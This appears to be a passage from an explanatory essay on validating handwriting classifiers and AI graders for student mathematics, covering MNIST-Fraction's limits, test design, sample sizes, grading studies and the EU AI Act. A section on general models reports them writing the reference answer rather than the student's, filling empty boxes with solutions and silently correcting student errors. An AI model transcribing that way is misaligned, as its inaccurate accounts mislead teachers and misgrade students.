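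The fraction bars vary because the handwritten 1s used to make them differ in slant and thickness, which is an advantage over straight lines drawn by computer. But each bar comes from a single pen stroke, lies roughly flat and spans the width that the program calculated for it. Students' bars can be too short, run into a digit or lie on top of a printed line. Many people also write fractions with a slanted bar, putting the 3 in 3/4 to the left of the 4 instead of above it. That layout may have no flat stroke, and the slash looks much like a 1.

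None of the formats that Ahadian and colleagues describe has a whole number beside the fraction, so the network has no examples of mixed numbers such as 2¾. A program that splits such an answer at the bar could attach the 2 to the numerator and output 23/4. The ordinary fraction 12/5 doesn't fit the listed formats either.

Ahadian and colleagues tried their network on real student answer sheets, which is the right kind of test. They call the results "highly promising" and include pictures of handwritten fractions that it detected, but they don't report the number of sheets, students or fractions, or give a separate score for the sheets. They say they compared the predictions with manual annotations, but they don't say whether the annotations covered the sheets, so it is unclear whether the 0.99 includes any student's writing. The sample size matters because a small trial can look perfect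 by luck. If the network had read 20 independent fractions correctly, with no errors, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

More recent datasets report at least basic counts. *HANS* (2026) has 5,213 images of answers by 745 students, including fractions, erasures and overwriting. *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025) uses 288 scanned answers by middle school students from a school network based in Ghana, and tests a model's ability to read an answer separately from its ability to grade it.

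Rosa, Cordeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizing Handwritten Mathematical Expressions of Vertical Addition and Subtraction*, ran something close to the missing experiment. They assembled 2,600 column sums from MNIST digits and photographed 300 real sums written by four people. They tested a detector on the sums of three of these people, one at a time, leaving that person's sums out of the real training images. The score is mean average precision, which has a maximum of 100 and depends on finding, locating and labelling each symbol correctly.

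| Training images | Average score | Lowest and highest score for one writer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 sums assembled from MNIST digits | 70.5 | 50.8 and 84.3 |
| About 200 real sums by the other three writers | 91.6 | 80.4 and 98.3 |
| Both | 95.2 | 87.6 and 99.7 |

About 200 real examples helped the model much more than 2,600 assembled ones. The assembled sums may even have had an unfair advantage, because their layouts and their plus, minus and equals signs came from the real collection. The test covered only three writers and used column sums rather than fractions, so these figures don't predict how Ahadian and colleagues' network would do. They do show that a model can learn from images built from MNIST digits and still lose a lot of accuracy on real pages.

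Summaries of the paper can easily omit these gaps. A research repository at Stanford University lists the paper by Ahadian and colleagues with a summary that an AI drafted from the abstract. According to the summary, the tool "effectively detected and analyzed handwritten fractions". The entry under "Setting and data" is only "Not stated in the abstract".

### Premise 3: does the score count the errors that matter?

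A teacher needs to know which fraction the student wrote. In the 11-class task, the label "fraction" is correct for an image of ¾, and the network doesn't have to identify the 3 or the 4.

That label may be very easy to get right. A fraction bar, a long flat stroke with ink above and below it, looks like none of the ten digits. A classifier could learn to respond to the bar, or simply to the amount of ink, without recognising any digits. Ahadian and colleagues didn't test this, though they could have done so by removing the bar from some test images or by adding images with a bar but no digits.

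An easy extra class also barely changes the average, so the overall score almost entirely reflects accuracy on single MNIST digits. If a network labels 99% of each digit and every fraction correctly, its accuracy over 11 equally sized classes is (10 × 0.99 + 1) / 11 = 0.991.

To get from the label to the value, a program has to find the bar, cut out the digits above and below it, label each one and keep them in order. Ahadian and colleagues show examples of this, but they don't report how often the program read the whole fraction correctly. If a program misread 1% of digits and its errors were independent, it would misread about 2% of fractions with two digits and 4% of those with four, even if it cut out every digit correctly. In Rosa and colleagues' experiment, the best detector had an average score of 95.2 for symbols, but the system got only 76% of the complete sums right, and 49% for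 the writer whose symbols were hardest to detect.

The program must also find the fractions on the page. A network that takes images of 56 by 56 pixels can't do this alone, so another step has to cut the page into pieces. Ahadian and colleagues don't describe one. Larger networks can also have this problem. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), a test for current AI models that read handwriting, warns that a model may recognise isolated symbols and still fail to preserve fractions or crossed-out work in longer calculations.

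Reading a fraction's value correctly may not be enough to mark the answer. For example, 2/4 and 1/2 have the same value, but a question may ask for the simplest form.

### What the result supports

The scores are good evidence that a small network can tell assembled fractions from single digits, and that it can label MNIST's digits about as well as other networks do. They also show that the images and labels are consistent enough to learn from.

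Ahadian and colleagues could fairly say that a short dataset paper need not include a classroom trial. Real student work is hard to collect, partly because it contains personal information, and someone has to label every page. A program can assemble any number of fraction images. Rosa and colleagues' results suggest using such images to supplement real ones, which raised the average detection score from 91.6 to 95.2. Ahadian and colleagues also promise an updated dataset with a more thorough evaluation.

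They call MNIST-Fraction a first benchmark for detecting fractions, which may be true if only fractions count. Larger datasets already existed for handwritten mathematics in general. *ImageNets for Math Handwriting Recognition* offers 100,000 synthetic images of calculus expressions, and Rosa and colleagues mention CROHME 2019 and HME100k, two collections with thousands of images of complex equations.

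This defence works for the dataset but not for the claim about grading. Ahadian and colleagues write that MNIST-Fraction could power grading systems through "its ability to accurately evaluate students' mathematical responses". That claim concerns students' handwriting and complete answers, for which they offer examples but no measurements.

As of December 2026, it is hard to find the promised update or any study by other researchers that uses the dataset. The paper doesn't link to the images, so outsiders can't easily check them for shared digits or test the same network on their own students' work.

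## What evidence would justify trusting the classifier on student work

Ahadian and colleagues tried their network on real answer sheets but reported no numbers. To support a claim about grading, they would have needed external validation, which tests a finished, unchanged system on separate data collected from its intended users. NIST gave buyers similar advice in 1992. A school or supplier can follow it with worksheets, a camera and people willing to do slow work.

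### Designing the test

Suppose a company sells a program that reads numerical answers on paper worksheets. The students are 7 to 11 years old and write in pencil, and their teachers photograph the sheets with their phones. A sound test of the program could go like this:

1. Write down the claim before collecting anything. It might be that the program misreads fewer than 1% of answers by students of this age, on this kind of worksheet, in teachers' own photographs.
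2. Pick schools at random from those that might use the program, then take whole classes. Teachers who choose the participants themselves may pick the neat writers.
3. Collect the sheets in ordinary lessons and let the teachers photograph them as they usually would.
4. Keep every page, including the crumpled, sideways and illegible ones. If the program can't find an answer, record that as a failure or as an answer for the teacher to read.
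5. Have two people label each answer independently, with "unreadable" as one of the options. A third person settles disagreements, but the original labels stay on record.
6. Freeze the whole system, including the image preparation and the confidence threshold.
7. Run it on the new pages and report all the results.

Pages can easily drop out at the fourth step. For *DrawEduMath*, a dataset of American school mathematics, Baral, Lucy and colleagues (2025) had teachers describe 2,376 images, then removed 15% of them because they were too blurry or might identify a student. If a program misread 1% of the images they kept and 10% of the ones they removed, its total error rate would be 2.3%. For *VEHME*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) started with 183,085 answers by Korean students and kept 90,456 after removing those that contained non-English characters. Both teams had good reasons, but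 a program in a classroom would still receive such pages.

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* excluded quizzes that its software could not process, often because students had written outside the boxes. It also left out one class section because the scanner had added lines to the pages. The paper describes these exclusions as independent of the grading results. Leaving these quizzes out is reasonable for measuring how well the program grades what it can process, but a school would also want to know how many quizzes it could not process.

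The people who label the answers should not see the program's output or the answer key, since either could influence how they read an unclear digit. They should first record what the student wrote, then whether it is right, so that the results can separate reading errors from marking errors. If the two people disagree on 2% of the answers, an error rate of 1% depends heavily on how the third person settled those cases. A second error rate for only the answers on which both agreed helps, because those errors are clearly the program's.

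Freezing a system is harder when it runs on another company's computers. While writing a benchmark for *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. By the time they ran the final evaluation, Google had retired that model and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A school that relies on a hosted model could likewise validate one version and then use another without noticing. Its contract should therefore name the exact version, and the school should test again whenever the version changes.

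The report should give error rates for digits, for whole answers and for students. Digit error rates help developers find faults, but a student's marks depend on whether whole answers are read correctly. A useful figure for students is the share who have two or more of their 20 answers misread. If the program passes doubtful answers to a teacher, the report should also give the share of answers passed on and the error rate among those the program accepts.

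All of this should be broken down by age, by letterform (such as crossed sevens or open fours) and by whether the student has a writing difficulty, because there is already evidence that AI tools work less well for some students. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that process both images and text, using real students' work. Every model did worse at describing the work of students who needed more help. The cause may be the mathematics more than the handwriting, but a school would have reason to worry in either case.

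### How many answers to collect

By the rule of three, a program that reads 300 independent answers without an error probably has a true error rate below about 1%. Most programs will make some errors, and each error raises the number of answers needed to support the same claim. The table shows how many answers are needed for 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%.

| Errors found | Independent answers needed | Measured error rate | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 0.5% | Answers needed at 20 per student |
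|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 22% | about 580 |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 32% | about 920 |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 39% | about 1,220 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% | 57% | about 2,050 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.59% | 77% | about 3,300 |

The fourth column shows that a test of 299 answers is risky even for a good program. A program with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would make at least one error, and so fail, 78% of the time. The researchers must also choose the size of the test in advance. If they keep adding answers until the program passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

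The last column allows for similarity between answers from the same student. It assumes the same measured error rate as the third column and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, which gives a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The test must therefore be nearly twice as large, and it can contain nearly twice as many errors. If a program makes no errors, its results contain no information about how its errors cluster, so the correlation has to come from a pilot study or a cautious guess.

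Students in one class may also resemble one another, because the same teacher taught them to form their digits and photographed their sheets. With m answers per student and s students per class,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ + m(s − 1)ρ_c

where ρ is the correlation between answers by the same student and ρ_c the correlation between answers by different students in the same class. Even a tiny ρ_c matters, because each answer has so many classmates' answers to resemble. With 20 answers from each of 25 students, ρ = 0.05 and ρ_c = 0.005, the design effect rises from 1.95 to 4.35. An error-free test would then need about 1,300 answers, or three classes.

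With only four answers from each student, the design effect would be 1.63, and about 490 answers from five classes would be enough. This sample would take less labelling and cover a wider range of classes. But four answers are too few to show which students' writing the program repeatedly misreads, so a supplier might collect 20 from some students and four from the rest.

Each group that gets its own result needs its own sample. If the classifier makes no errors on 100 independent answers by students with a writing difficulty, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 3%. The supplier can include extra students from this group, as long as it weights them by their actual share of all students when calculating the overall result.

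A program that misreads 1% of digits would almost certainly fail a test that lets it misread only 1% of three-digit answers. A higher limit takes fewer answers to support. If a school can accept a limit of 5%, about 60 independent answers read without an error would be enough.

### Comparing the program with people

Teachers misread answers too. The person who read NIST's student digits in 1992 disagreed with the labels on 1.57% of them. In a fair test, a teacher would therefore mark the same pages as the program, at normal speed, and both would be scored against the same labels. Because both mark the same answers, they can be compared using the paired comparison used for classifiers.

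*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison on homework from a university course on electrical circuits. It has 1,334 handwritten solutions by 29 students. For 513 of these, by 11 students, experts checked a full transcript as well as the grade. A vision-language model (a general AI model that accepts images and text) transcribed each solution, and GPT-5.1 graded the transcript. The table gives the share of solutions on which each grader agreed with the experts.

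| Who graded, and from what | Solutions with a transcription error | Agreement on whether there was any mistake | Agreement on the exact deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate assistant, from the page | Not applicable | 83.6% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.1, from the experts' transcript | Not applicable | 89.5% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.1, from Gemini 3 Pro's transcript | 37.6% | 87.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.1, from its own transcript | 71.5% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
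| GPT-5.1, from the transcript of a small open model | 85.4% | 75.1% | 56.9% |

The best AI system agreed with the experts more often than the assistant did on whether a solution contained a mistake, but less often on how many points to deduct. The four-point lead on mistakes may be due to chance, since there were only 11 students. Still, a school could judge the system better or worse than the assistant depending on which kind of agreement it counts.

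The table also helps separate reading errors from grading errors. GPT-5.1 graded much worse from a poor transcript, but it graded almost as well from Gemini's transcripts as from the experts', even though more than a third of Gemini's contained an error. Only 7.6% of those errors changed a grade. Most of the remaining disagreement must therefore come from the grading step and would remain even with a perfect reading score.

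### What recent tests on student work have found

Sun and colleagues also tested a remedy on the other 821 solutions, by 18 students whose work had not been used to design it. A program checked every solution that had lost points for likely transcription errors. GPT-5.1 regraded the solutions the program flagged, except for uncertain cases, which went to a teaching assistant. When GPT-5.1 had also transcribed the work, agreement with the experts on exact deductions rose from 66.9% to 75.8%, and the assistant had to regrade only 4.4% of the solutions.

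This is good evidence that targeted checking helps in one course, with new students. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the 821 solutions provide about as much information as 250 independent ones, so the 75.8% has a margin of about five points either way. The program also never rechecked solutions that had received full marks, so it could not find mistakes that GPT-5.1 had missed in them.

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, the calculus study that excluded unprocessable quizzes, covers far more students. Presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, it compares AI and human scores for nearly 800 students at the University of California, Irvine. On 3,945 answers, the AI's scores averaged 0.40 points below those of the teaching assistants. Depending on the quiz, 68% to 86% of the AI's scores were within one point of the teaching assistant's.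 One point is a generous margin for short questions, since one of the paper's examples is worth only three points.

Teaching assistants also make mistakes, so the researchers had more than 20 other people review the AI's work on 3,851 answers. They judged 79.8% of its evaluations fully correct, 9.6% acceptable and 10.7% incorrect. They also found problems in 12.4% of the transcripts. Because the reviewers checked the AI's output using its own rubric (the list of points to look for), they may have accepted some judgements that they would not have reached independently. The study is strong evidence of rough agreement on low-stakes quizzes taken at one university using answer sheets designed for the software.

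University exams offer a stricter test. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on a group activity in one course and supervised midterm exams in another. Gemini 3 Flash matched the instructor's decisions on individual rubric items 96% to 99% of the time in the activity and 89% to 93% of the time in the exams. The questions, cameras and students all differed, so it is unclear which change caused the drop, but the score from one course was a poor guide to the score in the other.

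A model also grades whole solutions correctly less often than it gets single decisions right. On an exam question with five rubric points, Gemini matched the instructor on 89% of decisions. If its errors were independent, it would have graded all five points correctly for only 56% of the students. Levine and colleagues conclude that Gemini is accurate enough for practice but that exams need something more reliable.

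There is less evidence for schoolchildren. Nguyen and colleagues trained a fairly small vision-language model, VEHME, to judge whether a student's solution contains an error and to find it. On 9,062 answers from Korean schools, it correctly judged whether there was an error 73.0% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best commercial model in the comparison, scored 75.4%. VEHME did much better than guessing, which would score about 50% because the answers were roughly balanced between correct and incorrect. But a teacher would still have to correct more than one in four of its verdicts.

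VEHME was also tested on FERMAT, a collection of handwritten solutions with deliberate errors. About 85% of these solutions are wrong, so a program that always answered "wrong" would score about 85%. VEHME scored 62.6%, and none of the eight other models in the comparison scored above 82%. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure on this dataset. The deliberate errors also may not resemble the ones students make.

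The university's announcement is more favorable to VEHME than the paper's results are. UNIST, the South Korean institute that led the work, said that VEHME could grade even the untidiest answers much as a human instructor would, and that it detected errors more reliably than commercial models on badly rotated or poorly written answers. But in the paper's test of the 100 most rotated answers, VEHME detected errors with 75% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 76%. VEHME was slightly ahead at locating the errors, scoring 66% against 65% for the best commercial model, a difference of one answer.

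DrawEduMath is closer to what a school might want to test on. Its 2,030 images come from American students between the second grade and high school, on different kinds of paper and in different lighting. Practising teachers wrote 11,661 questions and answers about them, such as what error a student had made. On a small sample that people checked, the best model of 2024 answered 59% of the teachers' questions correctly. Current models are much stronger, so this figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the images and the teachers' questions remain useful. In Lucy and colleagues' follow-up a year later, questions about students' errors were still the hardest for all 11 models.

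Small trials establish much less. *Handwriting-Based Mathematical Assistant Software System Using Computer Vision Methods* (Alkan and Oztel, 2025) describes a teaching program built on convolutional networks, the type of classifier that does so well on MNIST. The program solves sums and equations that students write in its interface, or checks their answers. The abstract reports "successful results" on images from 22 users but gives no accuracy. Even if the program had worked for all 22, it could still fail for up to 13% of users. The trial shows that the program can work for people other than its developers, which is a sensible first step.

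Larger tests are starting to appear. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses scripts from four university entrance exams, with 435 to 442 scripts and four to seven human graders per exam. Depending on the exam, 34% to 65% of scripts earned at least half the points, so the set includes plenty of weak work as well as strong. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) still describes the peer-reviewed evidence on handwritten work as a small but growing set of studies, and one of the studies it discusses used only 18 answers.

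### Whether general models have the same problem

Most of these studies used general vision-language models instead of digit classifiers. These models were trained on far more kinds of handwriting than MNIST contains, and they can use the rest of the page to interpret an unclear digit. In the calculus study, GPT-4.1-mini acceptably transcribed 84% of a difficult set of solutions, compared with 55% for Mathpix, a specialised program. A vision-language model is probably a better choice than an MNIST classifier for most schoolwork, but its benchmark scores can be misleading in similar ways.

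One reason is that a general model may give different answers to the same question. A trained digit classifier normally returns the same label every time it processes the same image. A vision-language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a page it reads correctly today may come out differently tomorrow. Kelly and colleagues measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants. They ran each question six times. If a model got c of the six runs right, the chance that four runs drawn from them are all correct is

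C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that is right five times out of six has an ordinary accuracy of 83%, but its chance of four correct answers in a row is 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models averaged between 96% and 98% on a single try. They answered all four variants of a question correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers, between 80% and 92% of the time. If every answer had been independent, the expected rate would have been only 52% to 72%. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions, much as a classifier's errors are concentrated on certain writers.

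Visual mistakes caused about 73% of the wrong answers. Reading text in images, including handwriting, was among the hardest tasks for the models and among the easiest for people. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. These results cannot be used as an error rate for schoolwork, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which makes the benchmark harder than ordinary use. The models also could not use tools, for instance to enlarge part of an image.

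General models can also write down the correct solution instead of the student's, a mistake a digit classifier cannot make. Levine and colleagues found that models sometimes invented text resembling the reference answer, mostly when a photograph was blurred or rotated. In the calculus study, GPT-4.1-mini sometimes filled an empty answer box with a full solution, until the researchers printed the words "Solution" and "Final Answer" inside the boxes. It also corrected some students' mistakes while transcribing them, though telling it not to reduced this to less than 2% of the samples. Baral and colleagues describe a student who had placed 18/6 at 2 on a number line. When asked which whole number it lined up with, all four models answered 3, which is the value of 18/6 but not where the student placed it.

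A teacher who checks only the answers that the program marks wrong can miss these errors, because they can make a wrong answer look right. In Levine and colleagues' study, cases where Gemini 3 Flash gave credit and the instructor didn't were 2.5 times as common as the reverse. A school that uses a general model should therefore also check a random sample of the answers the model marks right.

Studies that give the same current model's score on both MNIST and children's worksheets are hard to find, so the size of the gap is unknown. The tests on student work used models such as GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since overtaken. The newer models will probably make fewer errors, but a school can only find out how many by testing them on its own pages.

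### From a test to a classroom

An external validation tests only the program, but in a school its output will affect what teachers do. A trial can begin with the program marking work in the background, with the results hidden from teachers and students. Levine and colleagues did this, so no student's grade was at risk.

If the background results are good enough, the school can randomly assign some classes to mark with the program's help and others to mark as before. The main outcome should be the number of wrong marks that reach students after the teacher's review. The trial should also record how long marking takes and how often teachers overrule the program. Some teachers may trust it too much, as the experiment with Greek teachers suggests. To measure this, the organisers could add a few deliberate misreadings, count how many they catch, and correct the rest before returning the work.

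The evidence should include grading time, because careful checking can use up most of the time saved. *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* tested GPT-5 on 342 first-year exams at ETH Zürich. It compared the AI's total scores with the teaching assistants' using R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. When all the AI's decisions were accepted, R² was 0.85, which the paper describes as adequate only for low-stakes feedback. When 81% were accepted, R² was 0.89. To reach 0.95, people had to grade about 70% of the items themselves.

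Checking has to continue after the trial, since a new phone, worksheet or intake of students can change the error rate. Suppose a program normally misreads 1% of answers, and a school wants to know if this rises to 3%. It could check 100 random answers each term and investigate if it finds four or more errors. This would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time but detect the rise only 35% of the time. With 300 answers and a threshold of seven errors, the false alarm rate would be about 3% and the detection rate about 80%. These figures assume that the answers are independent, so the school should take them from many students. The sample must include answers that the program accepted with high confidence, because nobody else will look at those.

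### Reporting standards and the law

The REFORMS checklist can help a buyer see what is missing from a supplier's evidence. Published in 2024 by a group of 19 researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, it has 32 questions for scientific studies that use machine learning. They cover the population that a study's claims are about, how the researchers chose and prepared the data, how they prevented leakage, how uncertain the results are and what evidence shows that they apply elsewhere. A paper that reports only a score of 0.99 on MNIST could contain good answers to some of these questions, but no evidence about whether the result applies to a classroom.

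REFORMS is for research papers. For products, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, short documents that state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people and in different conditions. Neither format sets a pass mark, so a supplier can fill in both honestly for a program that reads handwriting badly.

Some of this is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act of 2024 classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including those whose results steer a student's learning. Suppliers of these systems must manage the risks, document the system, state its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Their test data must also suit the setting in which customers will use the system. MNIST alone is unlikely to meet that requirement for a primary school. The duties of schools that use such a system include monitoring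 how it works and assigning competent people to oversee it.

The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task. A supplier might argue that the exemption covers a program that transcribes digits for a teacher to mark, but the argument would be much weaker for a program that assigns the marks. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group of systems, until December 2027 at the latest. Any supplier counting on the later date should check the version of the Act now in force.

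### How much evidence for how much risk

A developer of a free practice app could fairly object that these requirements are out of proportion to the risk. If the app misreads a 7, the student sees a strange result and tries again, and nobody fails a course because of it. Requiring developers to recruit randomly chosen schools might keep a useful tool from the students who would benefit most.

The objection holds for the full programme, but a basic check of 300 answers takes less than two hours of combined work if two people each spend ten seconds labelling each answer. A supplier can also do the larger validation once for all its customers, so each school needs only a small local test. The app can further reduce the harm from errors by showing students what it read and letting them correct it.

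Even practice tools can do harm, as Li and colleagues found when a program marked students' wrong answers as right. Trusting a classifier should therefore require more evidence when more depends on its results.

| Use | Reasonable evidence before starting |
|---|---|
| Practice, where the student can see and correct the reading | A few hundred answers from several classes, with all pages kept and the errors published |
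| Homework marks that a teacher reviews | The supplier's external validation with results by group, a local check, and a trial that measures errors after review |
| Exams and grades that count | All of the above, a comparison with human markers on the same scripts, a person responsible for every mark, and a way for students to appeal |

A school's use of the scores may move down from the first row without anyone deciding that it should. A teacher may use a term's worth of practice scores to group students by ability, and a misread 7 could then affect what a child is taught for the rest of the year. Before using the scores this way, the school would need at least the evidence in the second row.
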